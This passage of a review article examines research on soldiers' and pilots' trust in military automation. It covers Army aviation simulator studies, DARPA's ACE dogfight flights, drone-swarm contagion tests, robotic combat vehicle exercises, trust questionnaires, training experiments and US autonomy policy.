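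The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. With them, comprehension was higher on both displays, and radio scores were also higher. But one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which was easier to remember for pilots who had chosen the handoffs themselves. Pilots given forced handoffs also couldn't automate tasks on their own initiative, so the experiment compared pilots who controlled the handoffs with pilots who had no say in them. It did not test letting the software act first and the pilot reverse its action, which might suit a crew under attack better than either.

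The evidence for an effect on trust comes mainly from where the aviators looked. With forced handoffs, they spent more time looking at the fuel task while the software was running it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of distrust. This was the only separate trust measure to differ significantly, and only just (p = .049). Ratings of trust did not differ between forced and voluntary handoffs. If trust is an attitude, closer monitoring of this one task may reflect distrust, but it may also be that pilots who did not choose a handoff look back to see what has happened.

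The advice to use opaque displays by default also conflicts with the plan-choice experiments, in which reasons and statements of uncertainty helped people reject bad recommendations. Unlike the displays in those experiments, the Army panel explained only the software's reasons for handing over a task, and gave no information about threats, routes or the evidence behind a label. The aviators also did not have to spot false identifications or bad routes, the tasks in which explanations had helped. An army could reasonably hide a workload graph from a busy pilot, but this experiment gives no reason to hide the cues that led a computer to classify an aircraft as hostile.

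### Reported trust and actual use

The same laboratory asked whether pilots use automation more when they say they trust it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators flew four trials of about five minutes on the same set of tasks. Automation was available for every task and was set to 70 per cent accuracy in two trials and 90 per cent in the others. The aviators could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers counted as delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which counted as compliance. They completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and rated their trust in this system after each one.

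A 10 per cent increase in use of the automation was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but not with lower perceived workload. Aviators who were generally inclined to trust automation also rated their trust in this system higher. Neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it (p > .48 in every case), and neither did the system's reliability.

The aviators delegated the fuel task at least once in 59 of the 68 trials and the joystick task in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. Pilots gain more by handing over the fuel and joystick tasks because these need continuous attention, while the other two need only an occasional response. The aviators' workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. They kept automation on longer when they had chosen it unprompted.

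Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, and it matches the weak links between trust and use in other experiments. The study's design may have widened the gap. The aviators' use of the system varied by task, but they rated it only once per trial, so the rating could not show that someone trusted it with fuel but doubted it on the radio. With 17 people, a correlation between general trust and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The two Army studies are also not independent, since they share a simulation and two authors.

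Low stakes may explain why reliability made no difference. Under the reliance rule given earlier, a machine must be more reliable to be worth using when errors have worse consequences. In a desktop simulation an error loses the pilot a few points, so even 70 per cent reliability may be good enough, whatever the pilot thinks of the system. In combat a missed warning can lead to the loss of the aircraft, so relying on the machine might make sense at 90 per cent but not at 70. Pilots might also start to act on their doubts about the system.

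The link between workload and compliance is more worrying for combat, though it comes from the same small study. The prompts were never deceptive, so accepting them under pressure was a sensible way to save effort. But an opponent who overloads a crew with decoys could also make it more willing to accept whatever the system suggests next. To measure this effect, researchers would have to insert bad suggestions at the busiest moments in a more realistic simulator and count how many the pilots refuse.

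## Simulator and flight tests with fighter pilots and autonomous aircraft

Aviators in the Army's desktop simulations lost a few points when the automation failed, but a fighter pilot whose aircraft manoeuvres on its own is aboard it, under several times the force of gravity and sometimes about a second away from another aircraft. The US Air Force and DARPA have been testing whether pilots in that position will let software fly while they do other work. Few of these tests measured trust, and those that did had few pilots.

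### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme aims to increase trust in combat autonomy, using the dogfight (a close-range fight between aircraft that can see each other) as its test case. The human would set the strategy, choose the targets and pick the weapon, while the software handled the manoeuvres. This resembles the playbook idea behind delegation interfaces, except that the pilot is aboard one of the aircraft carrying out the play. DARPA also wants to calibrate trust, which can conflict with increasing it.

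In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, software agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator by five fights to none. The pilot was the software's opponent and never had to rely on it. Colonel Dan Javorsek, a DARPA programme manager, told Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021) that the real goal was to team humans with machines. The simulations also gave the software an advantage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added that limit before the live flights.

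Those flights began in December 2022 on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how four teams flew their own software against simulated adversaries, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

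In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then met nose to nose. According to an officer of the Air Force Test Pilot School quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot on board could hardly notice a wrong turn, take over and correct it in that time, so the decision to trust the software has to come before the aircraft are close.

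DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) presents the dogfights as progress in trusted autonomy, but Hefron would not say who won because the result was classified. He said that in the 21 flights before the dogfights, the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI. This is better evidence of safe flying than of trust, since those pilots were there to watch the software. Even if nothing had changed between flights, 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of one takeover in every eight flights. But Edwards Air Force Base counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights, so a pilot who learned how the software behaved on one flight may have found it behaving differently on the next.

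Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a later, harder test on the X-62A. In late 2025, the pilots gave up control and the AI evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile. Test Pilot School students had trained the software in simplified, randomised simulations to see whether the skill would carry over to a real aircraft. One participant told Aerospace America that the flight was "extremely nauseating", which is a practical obstacle to the plan for pilots to do other work while the AI flies.

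Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights, in which the software took its targeting information from an operational sensor. The figures come from the manufacturer and measure only the aircraft's performance. When software steers by a sensor, the pilot has to trust the sensor as well as the software. The software can fly a perfect intercept against the wrong aircraft, so the pilot needs an independent way to check the track, as the air defence operator does.

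### Measuring trust during a dogfight

Most of the trust research took place in slower aircraft. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory has two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that record a pilot's physiological responses. DARPA used these jets to study whether pilots would leave a dogfight to software while they managed the wider battle. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held a related event in simulators.

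In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots fly nine live scenarios each. The pilots did a mission management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers estimated trust from whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload, then compared these measures with ordinary trust questionnaires.

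Like other records of behaviour, these signs do not reveal a pilot's reasons, and a pilot may disengage only because the test plan requires it. A more basic limitation is that they show how much a pilot trusts the software, but not whether the pilot should trust it. Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet sorted their measurements into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust.

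*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a set of slides on a display for the same dogfight problem, uses a borrowed method to sort them. The method compares the pilot's own chance of success, the software's real chance, and the chance the pilot believes the software has. The figures below are invented.

| Pilot's own chance of winning | Software's real chance | What the pilot believes the software's chance is | Verdict |
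|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 75% | Overtrust |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | Undertrust |
| 60% | 70% | 95% | Neither |

The pilot in the last row badly overrates the software but is still right to leave it in control. If a damaged sensor cut the software's chance of success to 55 per cent and the pilot's belief did not change, the pilot would be overtrusting it. A measure that counts only present mistakes would not show how close this pilot was to making one.

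The scheme also leaves out the reason for handing over the aircraft, which is to free the pilot for other tasks. If the freed attention were worth 15 per cent of the harm from losing the fight, the reliance rule given earlier would have the pilot in the first row hand over to any software with more than a 45 per cent chance of winning, and the supposed overtrust would be sensible. When losing means the pilot's death, few tasks are worth that much, but directing several other aircraft in a battle might be.

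Taylor's team designed three cues for a helmet display and tried them in virtual reality. A situation indicator showed whether the software rated the aircraft's position as offensive, neutral or defensive. A second cue showed the estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, calculated by a separate assessor, not the software flying the aircraft. The third warned of the direction and force of a coming turn.

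Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor warns that the estimate helps only if it is reliable. The manoeuvre warning did not fully work during the evaluation, and the team expected it to matter more in a real aircraft, where a pilot feels the turn. The designers also had to slow the display because the software reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for a person to follow.

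Pilots' opinions of autonomous software may depend on the difficulty of the fight as well as on how the software behaves. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), six Test Pilot School students took part in live dogfights in which a human pilot followed an agent's directions. The students' ratings of how appropriately the agent behaved varied with the difficulty of the adversary. The agent may have behaved differently against stronger opponents, or the students may have judged the same behavior differently in a harder fight. In the second case, pilots could lose trust in sound software simply because they faced a skilled enemy.

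*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which ACE partly funded, is the most direct test of a remedy. Pilots flew real combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomous agents in control of the aircraft, while doing other tasks connected with the fight. They flew with and without an "attention calibration system" meant to help them divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and their other tasks. Smith and Schnell recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, overall task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

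This is encouraging because the pilots were under real acceleration and the aid, which gave them something else to monitor, could easily have raised their workload. But average trust can rise without becoming better calibrated. An attention aid works as intended if pilots look at the autonomy more when it flies badly and less when it flies well. Testing this would require varying the agent's skill without telling the pilots and recording whether their gaze and willingness to take over changed with it. Simulated agents make such a test safer, but they fail only in ways the experimenters think of.

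### One faulty drone among four

A pilot who directs several drones has to judge each of them. Researchers call it the pull-down effect, or contagion, when one unreliable machine lowers trust in reliable ones beside it. Keller and Rice described it in 2009, and Jackson's thesis found it with two simulated drones. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested it on fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*

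Thirteen pilots, some retired, with experience of fighters such as the F-16 and F-35, each monitored four drones through six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by Mator and Piper from the start of the project, describes the procedure. In two scenarios all the drones flew properly. In the other four, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. If the pilot did not report the fault within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot picked one drone to strike a high-value ground target and rated trust and workload on seven-point scales. In some scenarios all four drones had the same name, "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others there were two of each, to test whether a visible difference between types would keep distrust of one drone from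 spreading to the others.

Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* that the faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Pilots found the faulty drone more demanding to work with, and higher trust went with lower workload. Lyons was surprised that the names made no difference and suggested that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the type of drone.

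The result is only limited evidence against the pull-down effect because the study had just 13 pilots. Each pilot rated 24 drones, of which 4 were faulty and 12 flew beside a faulty one. If a faulty drone lowered trust in the others by a moderate amount (half a standard deviation), a simple within-pilot comparison would detect the effect only about 40% of the time. Lyons warns that the sample was small and that others need to replicate the finding.

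The procedure also made it easy to tell the drones apart. The fault was visible and brief, and every pilot learned which drone had failed, if necessary from the battle manager. In combat, it may be impossible to tell which of four drones supplied a false track. The choice of a drone for the strike is also a crude measure of trust, because a pilot who had come to distrust all four would still have had to send one.

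Nor is lower trust in the other drones always a mistake. Suppose that a software update has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a fault that makes each drone fail on 30 per cent of missions, while a drone without the fault fails on 2 per cent. Before the mission, the chance that a given drone will fail is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 3.4 per cent.

If one drone fails, the chance that the update is faulty rises to 0.015/0.034, or 44 per cent, and the chance that the next drone will fail rises to about 14 per cent. A pilot would be wrong to trust the other three as much as before. The Air Force's planned drone wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, share core autonomy software across different airframes, so faults in different types of drone would not be independent. Pilots need to know whether a failure came from one aircraft's hardware or from code that all of them run.

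### Giving orders to drones from a cockpit

Pilots must be able to assign a task to a drone before they can trust it with one. Many experimental systems use a touchscreen tablet in the cockpit, which requires the pilot to look down, find the right control and take a hand off the aircraft's controls, perhaps during a hard turn. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) point out that current interfaces often accept only one kind of input, usually touch, and that a poor design can raise workload and reduce situation awareness, mostly when the operator controls several vehicles.

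A simple calculation shows when the burden becomes impossible. If a pilot directs N drones, each order takes t seconds of attention and each drone needs a new order every T seconds, then the share of the pilot's time that goes on orders is

Nt/T.

If a pilot controls four drones and each order takes 10 seconds, giving orders takes up 13 per cent of the pilot's time when each drone can work alone for five minutes. That share rises to 67 per cent if each drone needs an order every minute. If each needs one every 30 seconds, the pilot cannot keep up even by doing nothing else. A better screen reduces t, the time per order, but more capable software can increase T, the time each drone can work alone, by much more. A pilot who trusts the software too little cancels that gain by checking on it more often.

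Scielzo and Lin, of the military training company CAE USA, tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator with such a tablet. Each participant flew four missions with four drones to find and destroy enemy air defences. For each of five radar contacts in a mission, the tablet showed a confidence score, based on the drones' combined sensor data, for the contact being a real target and not a decoy. Participants could open the individual drones' data to check the score. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

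| Mission | Accuracy of the five scores, in order | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three wrong, then two right | 40% |
| 2 | All right | 100% |
| 3 | Three right, then two wrong | 60% |
| 4 | All wrong | 0% |

Participants rated their trust during the missions on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, which began well, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, which began badly. It did not differ significantly between the two missions in either pair, although the accuracy of the scores did. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission. If so, an enemy could let a system succeed at first and deceive it later.

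The evidence for anchoring is incomplete. Mission 3 had both a better start and more accurate scores than mission 1, so part of the difference in trust between them was justified. Scielzo and Lin also compared averages over whole missions, which include ratings from before the accuracy changed and could hide a late fall in trust. Their table of conditions gives a different pattern of right and wrong scores for missions 3 and 4 than their text does. The results fit the text, so the table above follows that version.

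The study also does not measure how much the tablet burdens a pilot, because no one flew without it. The researchers tried to raise workload by making some fishing boats hostile, so that participants had to steer around them. Participants reported a significantly higher workload in only one of the two missions with hostile boats, and Scielzo and Lin suspect the boats were not demanding enough.

In live flights, Lockheed Martin and the Iowa laboratory put a human "battle manager" in an L-39 jet with a touchscreen. According to the company's release, quoted by TWZ, the manager assigned targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. In October 2026 the Air Force announced a similar demonstration with a front-line fighter. ExecutiveGov reports that an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A jet,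 whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks.

These flights show that the division of roles ACE planned can work technically, but they were demonstrations, and the organisers published no trust data from them. An F-22 has a single seat, so its pilot has to fly the aircraft as well as direct drones. The pilot in the F-22 flight directed only one drone, which made it an easy test of divided attention, whereas the Air Force plans a fleet of 1,000.

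### When the machine does something unexpected

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) is by the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the YFQ-42A. Search writes that a single keystroke turned him from a pilot into something like a dog handler, the comparison that Wood recommends. When the autonomy software first flew live in one of these aircraft, its task was to hold an altitude and a speed within an area on the map. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded it to a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

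Search argues that the Air Force's manuals are wrong for such machines because they treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. An agent may find a good solution that its operator did not foresee, and an operator who stops every unexpected action gains little over using a remote-controlled drone. He proposes a manual for supervising agents on any airframe, which would rate each task by how hard it is for the software. Simulations would supply the probability of failure, and the risk rating would rise when the operator has little time to give orders. For example, a fighter pilot racing to an interception might manage one input every five minutes, so each of four drones would wait twenty minutes for its next order.

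It is difficult to tell a clever surprise from a dangerous one. In a flight test, stopping a strange turn does almost no harm, and Search was right to step in. In combat, stepping in might spoil a manoeuvre that would have saved the drone, while waiting might cause a collision. Probabilities from a simulator would help only as far as the simulator resembles the battle. Search concedes that an agent with an excellent training record can still err if the latest update has a bug, and that sensor data may be worse in live missions. His account also covers only one pilot's experience, on early flights with experts on call. Still, it suggests that training should include both kinds of surprise, so that instructors can count how often a crew stops a useful manoeuvre or lets a dangerous one continue.

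### An AI assistant for emergencies

Another trial gave the machine a smaller role. Stanford University and the Air Force Test Pilot School tested an AI "copilot" on an ordinary iPad that searches manuals and emergency procedures and returns guidance within seconds, while the pilot flies and makes the decisions. FlightGlobal reports that researchers used a simulator at Stanford to test rare and cascading failures that were too dangerous to attempt in the air. Separately, 24 test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through safety evaluation scenarios with and without the assistant. The aim was to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures.

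The Stanford team was still analysing the results when FlightGlobal reported on the trial, and planned to publish them in a paper. The number of pilots is large for a flight test, and the trial compared flying with and without the assistant, which many demonstrations don't do. Speed alone would be a misleading measure of success, because an assistant that quickly finds the wrong procedure can do more harm than a slow search by hand if pilots follow it as readily as others obeyed the false fire alert described earlier.

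Testing for that kind of overtrust would require some scenarios with wrong guidance. The assistant could also display the manual passage its answer came from, so that a pilot could compare the passage with the instruments in a few seconds. However, a correctly quoted procedure for the wrong failure would still look convincing.

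## Measuring and training soldiers' trust in exercises

Researchers have far less control in army exercises than in test flights, where pilots fly alone or in pairs in aircraft that record much of what they do. A platoon's vehicles are loud and shake, its soldiers are busy with radios and an opposing force, and the machine being tested may break down before the day is over.

These conditions worsen the known weaknesses of trust measures. A platoon cannot stop an attack to fill in questionnaires. A steep hill raises heart rates whether or not soldiers trust the machine, and a driver may steer by hand only because of an order, not out of distrust. Soldiers also pick up opinions of a machine from one another, so four ratings from one crew may reflect a single shared opinion.

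Andrea Krausman, Kristin Schaefer and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a toolkit that combines four ways of measuring trust in teams of soldiers and autonomous systems. Questionnaires record what crew members think of the machine, and recordings of their conversation show how they share information. Physiological sensors pick up signs of stress and attention, and behavioural records show when a soldier used the machine or took a task back from it.

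The measures are more useful together because they have different sources of error. If a crew's trust rating falls after a mission and they also switched off the robot's automatic driving more often, distrust is a likely explanation. If the rating falls but they used automatic driving as much as before, they may have had no alternative. Overload can distort several measures at once, because an overloaded crew may both talk less and leave the machine alone, so researchers also need to record the crew's workload.

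### Armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020 a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested armed robotic combat vehicles in live-fire gunnery and field exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied the crews with questionnaires, audio recordings, gunnery scores and group discussions after the runs. They built on methods from Wingman, an earlier Army demonstration that also paired gunnery crews with uncrewed vehicles.

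The soldiers commanded the robots from inside modified armoured fighting vehicles. Four soldiers formed two crews for these control vehicles, and eight served as operators and gunners in four robot crews of two. Including the control vehicles' crews, that makes three soldiers per robot crew, as many as a Bradley fighting vehicle needs. At that ratio, robots can keep soldiers further from enemy fire but don't reduce the number of soldiers needed. The ratio was a starting point, not a recommendation, because one aim of the experiment was to help the Army find the right crew size.

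The crews practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before the scored gunnery. An engagement needs at least 70 points out of 100 to pass, and the four crews passed 23 of 28 engagements. Three crews scored at least 600 points out of 700. The fourth, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to identify and engage targets.

Trust was low all the same. The table gives the average ratings from the robot crews.

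| Rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and other awareness systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The robot is intelligent (1 to 7) | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| The robot is safe (1 to 7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| The robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The robot is capable of autonomy (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

All ratings of the robot were below the neutral point of 4. The operators, who controlled its movement, trusted it least. The gunners also considered its self-driving a problem, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators' view influenced the gunners, much as gossip about false alarms changed people's response to warnings in the experiment that Lee and See describe.

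These averages come from very few people. They are consistent with seven answers from operators and six from gunners, but there were only four robot crews, so some soldiers probably answered more than once. Opinions of the awareness systems also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points in both groups. The gap between operators and gunners is plausible, but another platoon might not show it.

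The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new functions, even after substantial training. Driving is the clearest case. The self-driving software had technical faults and moved the robot slowly, partly for safety. Gunnery scores depend on time, so a crew had reason to avoid a slow mode even if it trusted that mode completely. In the discussions afterwards, soldiers mentioned safety, reliability, unfamiliar equipment, and systems that gave little sign of why they had failed. Faulty screens also made it harder to know what was around the vehicle.

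The good scores are therefore weak evidence about the autonomy, since the crews earned them partly without it. The low ratings also do not show that the soldiers were too suspicious. Researchers would need to know how often each function failed and how well the crew did the same task by hand to tell disuse from sound judgement, and Brewer and colleagues do not report these figures. Many functions were still in development, so caution may have been justified.

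In the study, researchers transcribed what crews said during four gunnery runs and used software to count words in different categories. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6 to 8 per cent of the talk in most runs, compared with about 2.7 per cent in ordinary writing and conversation. The share was about 4 per cent in the run with the lowest score. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words could indicate how well a crew works together, and perhaps how much it trusts the machine.

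This measure doesn't interrupt anyone. But a crew that finds no targets has little to say about seeing them, so a low count may only mean that the crew spots targets slowly. To show that the count measures trust, researchers would have to compare crews that spot targets equally well but differ in how much they trust the robot.

Brewer and colleagues also want the Army's after-action reviews, in which soldiers discuss what happened and why, to cover the robot's part in the mission. Replaying the robot's movements alongside the crew's conversation could show where the robot's actions differed from what the soldiers expected. The review would then provide both training and data.

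### A questionnaire for AI weapons

In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to find ways to show that AI systems are trustworthy and to measure whether operators trust them appropriately. The Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, took on the weapons work. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the centre collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

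| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks with no robots, with the robots expected in 2030, and with those expected in 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard how the drones fail |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought an opposing force for three weeks, by day and night, with simulated munitions |
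| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or fired an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The sequence ran from low to high realism, and the early events shaped later ones. The virtual environment used the terrain and scenarios of the table-top exercise and reproduced errors that operators and machines had made in the table-top and force-on-force exercises. In the force-on-force exercise, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. Unlike a single questionnaire at the end, repeated ratings can show whether training or combat practice changes trust more.

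The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones had mostly been tried on civilians or on young service members with little field experience. Staff at the West Point military academy advised them on the questions. In them, soldiers choose between the AI and a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, for tasks where a mistake can get people killed, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding fratricide.

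The team then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, on the answers from three of the events. If the questionnaire measured trust well, the groups should correspond to recognisable parts of trust. The first three groups made sense. They covered following the mission plan, the danger or negligence of the device, and how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction to the rest. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, and they attribute part of the problem to confusing questions that asked two things at once.

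The comparison with a battle buddy may also cause confusion. A soldier could trust a drone to drop a grenade accurately and still rate it far below a comrade, because a comrade does much more than that. A low score might then reflect what soldiers value in each other. The analysis also used data from at most 67 soldiers, who had used different machines, some of them only in simulation.

As of 2025 the team was still processing the data and had not published any trust scores. The live-fire event came closest to testing calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone operators into three groups whose systems succeeded to different degrees, so trust should have differed between the groups. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. With about six soldiers per group, it could in any case have reliably detected only differences in trust of nearly two standard deviations or more.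 The armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a round of practice. Experimenters have less control over a machine's reliability at a firing range than in a simulator, because at the range it depends heavily on the hardware.

The same laboratory gave soldiers four more questionnaires, after exercises and online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that soldiers wanted direct experience of a weapon in varied and adverse conditions, its past success and failure rates, and test results from people with no stake in the outcome. They also wanted the machine to show its status and how it had reached its output, and to have an emergency stop. The information they wanted resembles what the Autonomous Squad Member's displays showed, and the emergency stop would give them a way to act on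 it.

The researchers also asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. The average answer was 70 to 80 per cent. In free-text answers to another questionnaire, however, soldiers asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance of hitting friendly forces. If the AI's confidence is accurate, a report at 75 per cent is wrong one time in four, which is far from those standards. The questions covered several stages of an attack, so the soldiers may have been thinking of a first look at a target when they gave the lower figures. Unless the question states the consequences, a confidence threshold is a poor measure of how much risk a soldier would accept.

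### Training teams for a machine that fails

Measuring trust would be most useful to armies if they could also correct it. Johnson and colleagues tested two ways to train teams in *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021). Thirty teams of three flew missions with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team secretly worked for the researchers and played an autonomous agent, leaving 60 real participants. The researchers introduced failures of both the automation and the agent into the missions.

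One group of teams received coordination training, in which the agent set an example by passing on information at the right time. The researchers expected its teammates to adopt the same timing, a process called entrainment. A second group received trust calibration training, which stressed the agent's shortcomings. A third received control training.

Teams with coordination training had higher anticipation ratios, meaning members more often sent information before anyone asked for it. They also photographed targets faster and overcame more failures of the agent. Teams with calibration training reported trust that held up better over time, but they did not perform better than the control teams.

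The steadier ratings in the second result may be a sign of overtrust. They could also occur because people who have been told that an agent will fail in certain ways learn little new when it does, and so have little reason to trust it less. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some teams an agent that is worse than the training described and check whether their trust drops.

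The experiment suggests that a well-informed attitude is not enough. Team members who know the agent makes mistakes still have to notice a particular mistake, tell each other about it and work around it, and coordination training gave teams practice in those steps. This fits the weak link between trust ratings and behaviour in the Army's aviation studies. An army that can provide only one kind of training would do better to have teams practise communicating during failures than to lecture them on the machine's limits, although a longer programme could do both.

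The result applies only partly to combat. The participants flew a simulator, and a person played the agent, so the agent may have communicated more naturally than software would. If the researchers divided the teams equally, each kind of training had only about ten. Calibration training also needs someone who knows the machine's weaknesses. The Army had to rethink how it trained Patriot crews after the system's weaknesses led to fatal shootdowns in 2003.

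### Repairing and managing trust

Trust repair means restoring a person's trust after a machine has failed, for example by having it apologise, explain the failure or promise to do better. In one of the delivery experiments described earlier, even having the machine deny the failure protected trust, so any use of a repair technique should include checking whether the person ought to trust the machine again.

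Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that repairing trust is too narrow a goal. They say trust also shifts when nothing has gone wrong, such as when people lose sight of a robot or face a task with higher moral stakes. They propose managing trust throughout a mission so that it stays good enough for the task at hand, which they call "satisficing". They focus mainly on search and rescue teams but also mention defence workers.

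Before the mission, team members answer a short survey about their trust in the robots and learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. They also agree on when control will pass between robot and person. For example, a robot watching a target building should pass the decision to a human if it comes across a civilian who needs help to get away.

During the mission, software estimates each person's trust from signs such as gaze or whether people and robots move in step. If trust is too low for the task, the robot can explain its actions or change its behaviour. The robot can also lower the person's trust if it no longer suits the task. People can also take more control so that the task requires less trust in the robot.

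When a team trusts a robot less than a task requires, the system can raise the team's trust or lower the trust required, but it can safely raise trust only to the level that the robot's real ability justifies. Suppose that, on a common scale, the team's trust is 50, the task requires 70 and the robot's ability justifies 60. An explanation that raises trust to 70 would meet the task's requirement but leave the team overtrusting the robot by 10 points. The better response is to raise trust to 60 and have a person take over enough of the work that 60 is sufficient.

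C is the hardest of the three to know during a mission, because a robot that relies on a faulty sensor will also misjudge its own ability. T is also uncertain. Trust ratings at Fort Carson had a spread of over 30 points on a 100-point scale, and software that adjusted a robot's autonomy in response to signals that noisy might raise and lower it for no good reason.

Webb and Hunt outline a process but do not test the whole process on a working team. They draw on separate pieces of evidence from an experiment on how people come to trust unfamiliar robots in newly formed teams, a first look at movement in step as a measure of trust, and studies linking gaze to trust. They also cite a study in which information given beforehand changed how trustworthy people found a chatbot. That study supports briefing soldiers, but it also shows that a briefing can change trust even when the machine stays the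 same.

They also want briefings to correct false images of the robot, such as the idea that it is loyal like a trained dog. On this point they are closer to Hepworth and colleagues than to Wood, who recommends comparing robots to trained dogs. Soldiers do become attached to robots in the field, so a briefing would have to counter the effect of months of working side by side.

### What US policy asks of operators and interfaces

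The main US rule on these questions is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons' interfaces must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

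These requirements match much of what soldiers asked for in the Army surveys. But the directive sets no pass mark for an operator's understanding and no method for testing it, so a service could meet the requirement even with a poor course. CaTE's work might eventually supply a test, but its questionnaire is not yet reliable enough.

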